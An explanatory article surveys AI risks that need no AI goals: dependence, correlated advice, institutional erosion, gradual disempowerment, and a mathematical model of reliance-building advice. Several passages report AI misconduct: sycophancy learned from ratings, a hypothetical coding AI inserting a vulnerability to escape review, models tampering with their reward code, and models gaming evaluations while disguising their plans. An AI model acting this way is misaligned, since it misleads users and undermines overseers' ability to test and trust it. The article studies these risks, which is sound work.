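# AI Risks That Do Not Depend on the AI Having Goals

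## What it means for an AI risk to need no goals

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) could happen even if the software had no goals and did exactly what its users asked. People can stop practising a skill because software now does the work. Millions of people can ask the same assistant the same question and make the same mistake. A public office can receive so many well-written letters that its staff no longer have time to judge them. Most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe instead begin with a very capable system that does damage while pursuing goals that differ from those of its builders.

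AI risks that need no goals range from nuisances to, on some views, the end of human control over the economy and the state. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, people would lose that control step by step as AI replaces their part in running both.

### Taking the goals away

A threat model describes what would cause a harm, the steps by which it would happen, and what could stop it. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah splits a threat model for advanced AI into a development model (how people come to build the powerful system) and a risk model (how that system then leads to disaster). A proposed safeguard has to fit the development model for people to be able to apply it, and the risk model for it to prevent the harm.

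In the standard, agency-based threat model, harm comes from an AI pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend. DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed the literature for *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) and found that many threat models made similar arguments. In these arguments, developers train a capable system with feedback that is flawed or fits several goals equally well, and the system ends up with a goal nobody intended. It then seeks power, since power helps with almost any goal, and in the team's own version it also deceives its overseers. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. As AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells it, a machine ordered to make exactly a million paperclips does so, but it can never be quite certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for counting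 again.

A threat model depends on agency in this way if the harm would disappear when the system had no goals, even if it kept the same abilities and the same people used it for the same things. A system without goals never chooses an output because it expects the output to bring something about. The paperclip machine would then do no harm, because its goal was the only reason to convert the solar system. People would still lose a skill if software did the work for them, so that harm does not depend on agency.

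Removing a system's goals might also weaken its abilities. This is a fair worry for a system that runs a company for a year, since much of its ability lies in sticking to a plan. But a fluent, cheap, mostly correct answer is enough to cause the harms discussed here. Some researchers are even trying to build roughly what the test imagines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes work on separating agency from predictive ability to make non-agentic systems that are trustworthy by design. If such a system replaced every chatbot in the world, the paperclip problem would shrink a great deal. People would still take their questions to the new system, and would presumably ask it more questions because they had better grounds to trust it.

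### Four pathways

*Dependence* is the state in which a person or organisation can no longer do a task acceptably, or at all, without the AI. The AI does the task well, so people do it less often. Their skill fades with less practice, or the people who had the skill leave the organisation. If the AI is then unavailable or wrong, nobody can step in. Reliance is how much someone's behaviour follows the AI's advice at a given time, and it may be harmless. A driver who follows the satnav but can still read a map is relying on it without being dependent. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* describes a case closer to dependence, in which a student feels "stupid" when trying to draft text alone. The article compares another student's relief on going back to the AI with substance addiction, but an anecdote is weak support for that comparison. Feeling unable to write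 is also not the same as being unable, and telling the two apart requires measuring unaided performance, which is how well someone does without the AI. The article is right, though, that a liking for convenience would be enough to cause dependence.

Whatever its aims, a system can sway people merely by being the source they consult first and most often, which is called *influence by availability*. An assistant is always at hand, so people ask it before they ask anyone else. Its answer determines how they understand their problem and which options come to mind, and their decisions drift towards its defaults. Say a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, and the tenant asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot treats the problem as a matter of writing a firm letter, so the tenant writes one and never thinks of the free advice office down the road. The chatbot did not lie or argue for anything. *AI Poses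 Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of effect with decades of research on the press, which found that media seldom convert people directly and have more influence by setting the agenda and framing the issue. The paper adds that competitors can attack a newspaper's slant because it is public, whereas a chat is private.

*Correlated advice* is advice to many people that tends to be wrong in the same way at the same time. It arises when many people consult a few similar models and get similar answers, so errors add up instead of cancelling out. An accountant who misremembers a filing deadline makes a few dozen clients late, but a popular assistant with the same wrong date makes much of a country late in the same week. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes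 a monoculture, where hundreds of applications use one model, from the case where separate models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. The second case is easier to miss, because someone who checks one assistant against another may believe they have an independent second opinion when both assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

The last pathway is *institutional erosion*, the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its job, such as judging cases or checking research. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a public office that receives comments and appeals. Writing one used to take enough effort that staff could read all they received. AI removes that effort, and the queue grows. The office responds with fees, longer forms or automatic filters, and the people with the least time and money give up. For example, a resident who dislikes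 a planned car park might have a chatbot turn a few complaints into four well-argued pages, and six hundred neighbours might do the same, all of them sincere. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials lose information even if the number of letters stays flat. Officials used to take a careful letter as a sign that its writer knew and cared about the matter, and they can no longer infer this from fluent prose.

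### Harm that nobody planned, and harm that training favoured

"The AI had no goal" can describe two different situations, and people often confuse both with a third, in which the AI does have a goal.

Sometimes harm occurs without anything pushing towards it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. The software was meant to help find tumours. If the doctors did lose skill, that loss did not affect how well the software worked, and no process selected for it.

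Flattery is different, because a process did select for it. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so training favours answers that agree. Researchers call the result sycophancy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, cites an experiment in which users asked a model to assess an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. The optimisation took place during training, and the finished model need not be aiming for the user's approval. The behaviour is still harmful. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that when an assistant also remembers its user across conversations, the user's beliefs get steadily harder to revise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model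 over this behaviour, which in their view dealt with part of the problem but did not remove the incentive to train for approval.

Shah and colleagues imagine a coding AI that has learned to care about getting its changes accepted, not about whether the code is good. It slips a vulnerability into the software so that it can later deploy code without review. Without that goal, it would have no reason to add the vulnerability, so this harm fails the test that the doctors' lost skill and the flattery both pass.

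The line between flattery and planning is blurry. Shah and colleagues classify sycophancy as misalignment, because its cause lies in the model and its training, and they list sycophantic models among those with "short-horizon goals". They also report an experiment in which models that had been rewarded for small cheats such as sycophancy occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. A habit of pleasing people might therefore grow into something more like a goal. Ordinary flattery still counts as a risk that needs no goals, because it hardens the user's beliefs whether or not this happens.

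The distinction also affects who can address the harm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that an overloaded office stays overloaded however well developers align their models, whereas flattery and sameness of opinion are partly side effects of alignment training. Developers could reduce both by training differently, but they would lose some of the consistency and safety they were training for.

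### Misuse

Misuse can also cause harm without the AI having goals. If a criminal uses an AI to attack a power grid, the criminal supplies the goal. So the harms discussed here must also be ones that no human intends.

An episode from before chatbots shows how similar misuse and unintended harm can look from inside an institution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. If someone did this with a chatbot in order to paralyse the office, that would be misuse. The six hundred neighbours in the car park case are not misusing anything. The clerk is overwhelmed in either case, but the remedies differ. A developer can respond to misuse by refusing requests, watching for suspicious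 accounts and restricting access, but none of the neighbours is a culprit whose access it could restrict.

Companies are harder to classify. A firm that tunes its assistant to keep people chatting wants revenue, but it may know about the other effects. A commenter on the essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the law's finer scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Much commercial behaviour would fall in the middle. It seems reasonable to count such cases as goal-free if the harm is a by-product, though the lack of intent is then a weak excuse.

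### Structural risk and systemic risk

The idea that AI could do harm without misuse or malfunction can be traced fairly clearly to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Most discussion at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels consider only the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the system or the system misbehaving. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people act in. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent (and still disputed) reading this helped bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They also compared such risks to an avalanche, where it can be more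 useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off. Changing one person's behaviour could greatly reduce the danger from misuse or an accident, but it would do very little about a structural risk.

Structural risk was meant as a perspective on risks, but people soon began to use it as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues against this. Almost any risk has structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is" structural. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake for fear of looking worse than their competitors. The crash was surely both an accident and a result of incentives, though it looked like a failure of machine vision. Commenting on the post *Why I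 hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that "structural" tends to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, while people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents".

"Systemic risk", the term now more common in policy, comes from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than its parts, as when a run on one bank spreads to the rest. It has at least two meanings in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society, including lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act applies it to the most capable models, and regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues think this is the wrong measure, since a small model embedded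 in critical infrastructure could do systemic damage and a huge one that few people use might not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) comes closest to the test of removing the goals, because it says that systemic risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly. Its list includes "enfeeblement", which is society-wide dependence on AI. It also includes the concentration of power, which somebody may well be pursuing on purpose, so even this category is not quite the same as harm without goals.

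Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy identifies one class of such risks but sets it aside. Shah and colleagues divide AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Their examples include companion apps that draw people away from real relationships, AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, and everyone relying on the same assistant for morally important decisions. They leave these risks out because, they say, each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They do expect better alignment techniques to help others put solutions into practice.

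This division of labour is defensible, and they call the problems serious. It is more persuasive for the overloaded planning office than for correlated advice, since a developer has some influence over how similar its model's answers are. The remark about time is the weak point, because having plenty of time helps only if somebody notices the trouble and has the standing to act on it, and institutional erosion makes both less likely.

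### Goals still matter

None of this shows that AI systems lack goals or that worries about goals are out of date. A May 2025 article in AI Frontiers argued that language models do not behave like the relentless maximisers of the older literature because they learned by imitating people. But it also warned that newer models, trained to reach correct answers through long chains of reasoning, might behave more like those maximisers. AI agents in 2026 do show goal-like misbehaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in their evaluations, and in experiments some have learned to disguise their plans for doing so.

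Harms that don't require an AI to have goals therefore add to the harms that do, and can make them worse. An organisation that can no longer work without an AI system will hesitate to switch it off, even with good evidence that the system is misbehaving. Large volumes of plausible paperwork also gradually weaken institutions, including the public bodies that would have to order the system switched off.

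## Arguments that people could lose influence step by step

The first half of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could gradually lose influence over society. Christiano thought this because machine learning is very good at improving whatever people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For instance, a city wants less crime but measures reported crime. A system trained to lower that number might at first mostly prevent crime, but with enough optimisation it could also make people less likely to report it. Christiano expected similar problems across business and government, until people had lost any real ability to influence where society was heading. He argued that AI would probably not go wrong through a sudden takeover. The gradual failure requires only training that rewards the wrong thing, as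 happens with chatbot flattery, whereas the second half of the post is an agency-based threat model about AI systems that come to seek influence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks. They say institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and thought. In their account, AI removes that need, and competition rewards the firms and governments that replace people. They argue that the economy, culture and the state may fail to correct one another, because each can weaken the others' checks. They describe an outcome in which humans can no longer command resources or influence events. If that is permanent, they count it as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any lasting, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

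### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every large society so far has needed its people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore sell mostly to people, who can buy things mostly because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies had a limit, because when one ruined a community, that community tended to lose out to its rivals and the ideology disappeared with it.

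Some of the best evidence that people could lose influence when their governments need them less comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Such a government can keep power by paying off the elite and the army, and its citizens take less part in politics. Norway is an exception, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one before it found oil. Pensioners also keep their influence. They do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most voters still work. No historical case shows whether votes would protect a whole population whose labour nobody needed.

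### Replacement and competition

The claim that AI will remove the need for people is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become good at that too, and eventually at nearly all cognitive work. They illustrate the economics with a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. If real economies behaved like this, rising wages would not show that workers were safe from a later collapse.

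Competition could push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI even if nobody involved wants humanity to lose influence. Experienced employees take years to train and can't be copied as software can. Employers must also follow minimum wage laws and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, few of which have equivalents for AI. A company whose staff check every AI decision may lose business to one that skips these checks, and governments face similar pressure when their rivals automate armies or administration. Economists can test part of this argument by studying whether firms that hand decisions to AI outcompete more cautious ones. They may not, if the AI makes expensive mistakes or customers prefer to deal with people.

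The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object that any such loss of influence would take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and regulation slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. If this is right, societies would have time to adapt.

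Slow adoption is a good objection to predictions of early disempowerment, but the argument doesn't require disempowerment to happen early. Human abilities could still decline before AI is widely adopted. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace. A hospital that expects software to read its scans in ten years has less reason to train radiologists now, and a medical student has less reason to become one. The hospital could end up short of radiologists before the software is ready.

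### Could the economy, culture and the state correct one another?

Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would deal with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would come to depend on the state just when the state no longer depended on their taxes. Similarly, a government with the power to regulate AI-made media could protect citizens from manipulation, but it would also gain more control over what they read. When people use one system to restrain another, the restrained system can easily end up influencing the first. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and culture.

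This step needs the strongest assumption, which is that the economy, culture and the state will all reduce human influence at once and that nothing will be strong enough to stop them. The tobacco case shows only that one system can weaken the checks in another. The reason given for expecting the broader change is that all three have an incentive to replace people with something cheaper and better. That is plausible, but opposing pressures can outweigh even a strong incentive.

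Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds it back, and so leave out how societies respond to new technology. People who lose jobs or influence tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. A worldwide loss of influence would also require very different political systems to fail in the same way, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and the Chinese state controls it tightly.

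The complaint is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and that countries which hold back could fall behind those that don't. But they discuss resistance only briefly, which is a real gap in an argument that depends on resistance failing. Jedlička's examples, however, are less reassuring than they look. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest interrupted them. He also thinks people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. His objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline in human influence less likely, but a long decline in some countries is still quite possible.

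Another hope is that everyone will have their own loyal AI. It could follow legislation, read contracts, warn its user about bad deals and negotiate at machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list such "AI delegates" among the things worth developing. Delegates would help where people lose out because they are slow or badly informed. They would do less about the loss of bargaining power, just as a brilliant lawyer doesn't free a tenant from having to pay rent. Loyalty to individuals doesn't prevent a collective loss either, since a thousand managers could each get honest, loyal advice to replace their staff. To prevent that, delegates would have to help people agree to hold back, and keep to the agreement even when breaking it would benefit them. Very capable delegates might manage this, but that is a further assumption.

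### Would a few people end up with the power?

Many people expect power to pass instead to the few humans who own or command the AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the existing debate often focuses on this outcome, and some of their own points support it. Automated officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle, which makes them attractive to any ruler who can control them.

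They answer that oversight may fail even for those in charge, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to follow. A company that insisted on strict oversight could also lose to one that didn't. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the entrepreneurs were also people, the comparison shows that today's owners could lose power, but not that no human would take their place.

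Concentrated power therefore seems at least as likely as a loss of power by everyone. The difference might be small for most people, who would lose influence in both cases because nobody needed them. It matters more for prevention, because if somebody is seizing power on purpose, courts, legislatures and rivals have an opponent they can try to stop.

### Collapse after many small failures

A gradual catastrophe could also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the cause would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions would build up and weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, caused an irreversible collapse. In Jedlička's summary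 of Kasirzadeh's main scenario, the disruptions include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario that needs no final shock or collapse and in which the economy could grow quickly throughout. In the milder version, people stay well off but lose their say. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. People struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities only in the harsher version, where AI-run industries outbid them.

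The two accounts have different warning signs. Someone who expects an accumulative collapse would look for fragile infrastructure and falling trust, but gradual disempowerment could be well advanced while everything seemed to work. Kasirzadeh's list of social risks also includes cyberattacks and propaganda, which people carry out on purpose, so only part of the harm in the accumulative scenario is unintended.

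Her hypothesis also relies on critical thresholds of damage, beyond which society can no longer absorb a shock. She names some factors for estimating these thresholds but leaves the estimate to others, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Without an estimate, it is hard to tell whether a run of cyberattacks and bank failures is the early part of a collapse or a bad decade from which society will recover.

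### Damage from ordinary use

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI can ruin an institution simply by being used as designed. They use "institutions" to mean shared norms and rules, such as those of law, journalism and higher education, which courts, newspapers and universities put into practice. They call current AI systems "a death sentence" for these institutions.

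These arguments begin with expertise. If the AI seems good enough, managers have a financial reason to use it in place of skilled staff. The institution then gradually comes to depend on the AI, and fewer staff pass on what they know. If the AI is wrong, somebody has to spend time finding and fixing its mistakes, or the mistakes spread. The institution therefore loses in both cases, although how much it loses must depend on how often the AI is wrong and what staff do with any time they save.

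AI can also hide the reasoning behind decisions that people ought to be able to question. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax authority telling someone that they owe $100,000, when officials know only that a supposedly reliable AI system calculated the amount. No official can give the taxpayer any reasoning to dispute. They also argue that an AI system would not show the moral courage to defy its instructions. They contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error.

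Their last concern is that AI reduces the contact through which colleagues learn to trust and disagree with one another. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients came to see the sender as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy. But this is evidence about bad AI output, and people presumably resented careless colleagues before AI too.

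In a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with ideal courts, universities and newspapers, when real ones often fall short. A tax office that already sends out unexplained bills has little transparency to lose, and one with a two-year backlog might serve people better with AI. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", which makes it more necessary to compare AI with institutions as they are.

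They also discuss a proposal to use AI in public offices only where humans stay accountable and staff can check its work. They answer that organisations under pressure to save time and money tend to weaken such rules. This is often true, but the problem then comes from budgets and managers, which undercuts the claim that the technology destroys institutions by its nature. An institution that could resist the pressure might use AI safely. Their claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is also out of date. A narrower version of the argument is more believable. An institution that uses AI to save labour, without doing anything to keep its staff skilled and its decisions open to challenge, will probably get worse at its job. That would be bad in itself, and it would also weaken the bodies that people would need to regain lost influence.

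### When would the loss be permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions and take them back. People might hand over a great deal and still keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. To show that a loss would be permanent, one has to explain how AI takes over important authority, how people lose meaningful influence as a result, and why they would have no realistic way of regaining it. Evidence that people have lost influence, or even that they have failed to regain it by a particular date, would not prove that recovery is impossible.

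Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that they will lose it for good. Citizens of a crumbling dictatorship may have little influence but a low risk of losing it for good. Citizens of a prosperous democracy that had let its last independent experts retire might be in the opposite position.

The same paper shows where gradual loss belongs in an estimate of overall risk. Let E be a permanent existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Then

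P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Let C be the catastrophe and E be any permanent outcome. Then P(E and C) equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability of avoiding every permanent outcome if the catastrophe happens. Gradual disempowerment without a disaster belongs in P(E and not C), which an analyst who considers only disasters in effect assumes is zero.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why recovery might fail. Oppressive governments of the past still needed people, which limited what they could do and sometimes brought them down. If machines do the work, a general strike has no force, so past recoveries from dictatorship are weaker grounds for optimism than they seem. Losing that leverage would make recovery harder, but recovery would fail only if every other route back closed as well.

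*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a loss of human influence could become permanent. In this account, governments keep moving money and skilled analysts from long-term planning to the latest crisis. Once their planning capacity falls below a threshold, they never choose to rebuild it, because doing so would take resources from crisis response and mean competing with AI systems that already do the work. In the paper's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they adopt safeguards such as ways to contest AI decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are poor evidence that the loss would become permanent in practice.

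### What could be measured

Argument alone can show that people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked, so aligning each system with its user would not be enough to rule this out. Argument cannot settle how likely this outcome is, however. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, but their premises do not imply that probability or any other.

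Researchers can check some of the premises against data. If AI were removing the need for human labour, the share of GDP that goes to workers should eventually fall well below its long-standing level of about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. For culture and politics, they suggest looking at how much popular content AI produces, how complex legislation has become, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. The claims about ordinary use are easier to test, because researchers can measure how well people perform without AI and count the extra paperwork institutions receive.

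It is hard to tell whether AI is adding to people's influence or replacing it. A minister who drafts a bill with AI may be getting more of what she wants, or she may be signing whatever the AI suggests, and the bill could look the same either way. It would help to know how often ministers reject the AI's draft and whether they could write one without it. Nobody can observe in advance whether a loss of influence will be permanent. But an organisation can find out whether it could still go back to working without AI by switching it off for a week and recording which work stops.

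## Mathematical models of reliance and of shared error

The argument that people could gradually lose influence leaves open how large the effect would be and what it depends on. Mathematical models of single steps in the argument can help with the second question. They simplify human behavior drastically, so their numbers are not forecasts, but they make it easier to see which assumption produces the harm, and therefore what to check if one doubts the conclusion.

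### An adviser that can only talk

An old proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe is to let it only answer questions, since people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that people are free to ignore any single answer but may lose that freedom over a year of daily use. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions soon stops checking them, and eventually can't work out the route alone.

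Oberman's model follows one number, e, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. At e = 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at e = 1 the adviser in effect acts through the person. After each exchange, reliance changes according to

e(t+1) = (1 − d) × e(t) + h × (1 − e(t))

The first term is the reliance left over from the previous round after a fraction d of it fades, for example if someone goes a week without opening the app. The second term is new reliance. It is the product of h, which measures how strongly the latest message builds the habit of following advice, and 1 − e(t), the share of behaviour that doesn't follow the advice yet. Growth therefore slows as reliance rises. With h = 0.1 and no fading, one message raises a person's reliance from 20% to 28%, but from 80% only to 82%.

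If every message has the same h, reliance settles at h/(h + d), wherever it started. With h = 0.03 and d = 0.01, that is 75%. An assistant might have such an h just because it is convenient, although Oberman later assumes that a plainly helpful answer builds no reliance. The equation also ignores the quality of the advice, so bad advice never lowers e, whereas real users who have been misled presumably check the next piece of advice. Oberman left quality out on purpose, to prove guarantees that hold for advice of any quality.

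### When building reliance pays

In each round of the model, the adviser sends the user one of two kinds of message and earns approval. Answering as helpfully as possible leaves reliance unchanged. An engaging or flattering message builds reliance but is slightly less useful, which lowers approval in that round by c. Users who already rely on the adviser second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher, so approval also includes a bonus of a × e. A reliance-building message therefore lowers approval now but raises it slightly in every later round.

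Whether the investment pays depends on how much the adviser's reward takes the future into account. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's. The first reliance-building message pays for itself if the discount factor is above

c / (a × h + c × (1 − d))

In Oberman's example a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and d = 0, so this patience threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The first message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, which is above the threshold, those additions are worth 0.19, so the message is worth sending. Later messages gain less because less behaviour is left to win over. The gain is 0.19 × (1 − e), which falls to the cost of 0.1 when e is about 0.47. The best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds and simply answer from then on.

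A message that builds reliance lowers approval at first, and if the relationship ends early, later gains may never make up for that loss. In a session of 15 rounds, the first such message has 14 rounds in which to raise approval, and the total gain is 0.097, slightly less than the loss. In a session of 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102, which is enough. So the adviser that maximises approval never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. The exact numbers apply only to this example, but a tester who used short conversations could find the adviser perfectly helpful and be wrong about how it behaves with long-term users.

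A more patient adviser does more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99 and everything else the same, the adviser keeps going until e is about 0.90. Oberman contrasts this with the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's model of addiction, in which the addict does the planning and impatience makes addiction more likely.

The person in the example would always choose a hard, valued task over an easy one, but both of the adviser's messages point towards the easy one. At e = 0.47, the person can be sure of doing the hard task in only about 53% of rounds.

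### What checks, caps and resets limit

Suppose a developer checks at launch that no single message can change a person's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance allows. In the model, every message passes this check because a message can only affect the share of behaviour that follows advice. The check is accurate on the first day and stays satisfied while e climbs from 0 to 0.47. Oberman proves that the level of reliance at launch gives no useful limit on the eventual loss unless the developer also knows how far into the future the adviser's reward extends. A stricter check of the same kind would fail in the same way, because the conversation changes the quantity the developer measured.

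A cap keeps e below a ceiling whatever happens in the conversation. In the example, a cap of 0.2 would guarantee that the person gets the hard task in at least 80% of rounds. Oberman's limit for the general case is much looser. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%. A cap also can't reverse decisions. If an adviser recommends selling the family home in every round, and the person has a 10% chance of following the advice each time, there is an 88% chance that the house is gone after 20 rounds. And unless the cap is very low, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to it.

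Resetting reliance after a fixed number of rounds removes that reason if the sessions are short enough (15 rounds or fewer in the example). It does not limit the adviser's influence within a session, which can be large if the user starts out trusting. Like the cap, it does not change past decisions.

In the simplest version of the model, a reset returns the person's reliance to zero. In practice, a developer can wipe the software's memory, but someone who consults the assistant every morning keeps the habit. Oberman allows for some reliance to survive the reset, and for many real users this remaining reliance may matter most.

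These results depend on the assumption that the adviser's own messages change how much people rely on it. If something outside the conversation fixed e, the launch check would be sound. The model also allows only two responses, following the advice or doing what one would have done anyway. It leaves out the driver who sees a suggested detour, guesses that there is a traffic jam and picks a third route, though much sensible use of advice is of this kind.

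### Approval without a plan

Oberman's adviser chooses messages because of the approval they will bring later, so it counts as goal-directed. Oberman agrees that anything optimised for approval has a goal. On that reading, this is a model of an agency-based threat.

But the result depends only on which messages the adviser sends, and training could produce the same messages without the adviser planning anything. For example, a company might test several versions of an assistant for six months and keep the one with the highest average rating. If users who rely on an assistant rate it more generously, a version that happens to build reliance would tend to win, even if it expected no later benefit. The patience in the formula would then come from the length of the company's test.

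This suggests that training on ratings of single replies should be safer, since those ratings don't depend on later rounds, but only if building reliance lowers approval. People often enjoy flattery, in which case c is zero or negative and the patience threshold disappears. Training on single replies would then also favour reliance-building messages, and short sessions would offer no protection.

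Oberman also measures loss in an unusual way, by what people can still guarantee for themselves if the adviser sends the worst possible messages. This guarantee shrinks as e rises, even if the adviser does no damage because it always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The measure follows the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they are at someone's mercy, even if that person is kind. People who care only about results would count the smaller guarantee as a risk, but not yet as a harm.

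The model holds constant what the person could do alone, so it leaves out skill that fades through disuse. Skill can fade without any incentive on the adviser's part, and Oberman notes that neither a cap nor a reset would restore it. The model's safeguards therefore do not address dependence, the harm that has least to do with goals.

### Many people, one piece of advice

The effect of shared advice on a population is easier to calculate. Suppose that each morning, each of a million drivers takes the northern motorway with probability p and the southern one otherwise. If we count north as 1 and south as 0, the variance of one driver's choice, a measure of how much it varies from day to day, is p(1 − p).

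The variance of the total is the sum of all the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different drivers. There are N drivers, who contribute N × p(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and if r is the correlation between any two drivers' choices, each pair contributes r × p(1 − p). Adding these gives

Var = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents that compete for a limited resource such as electricity.

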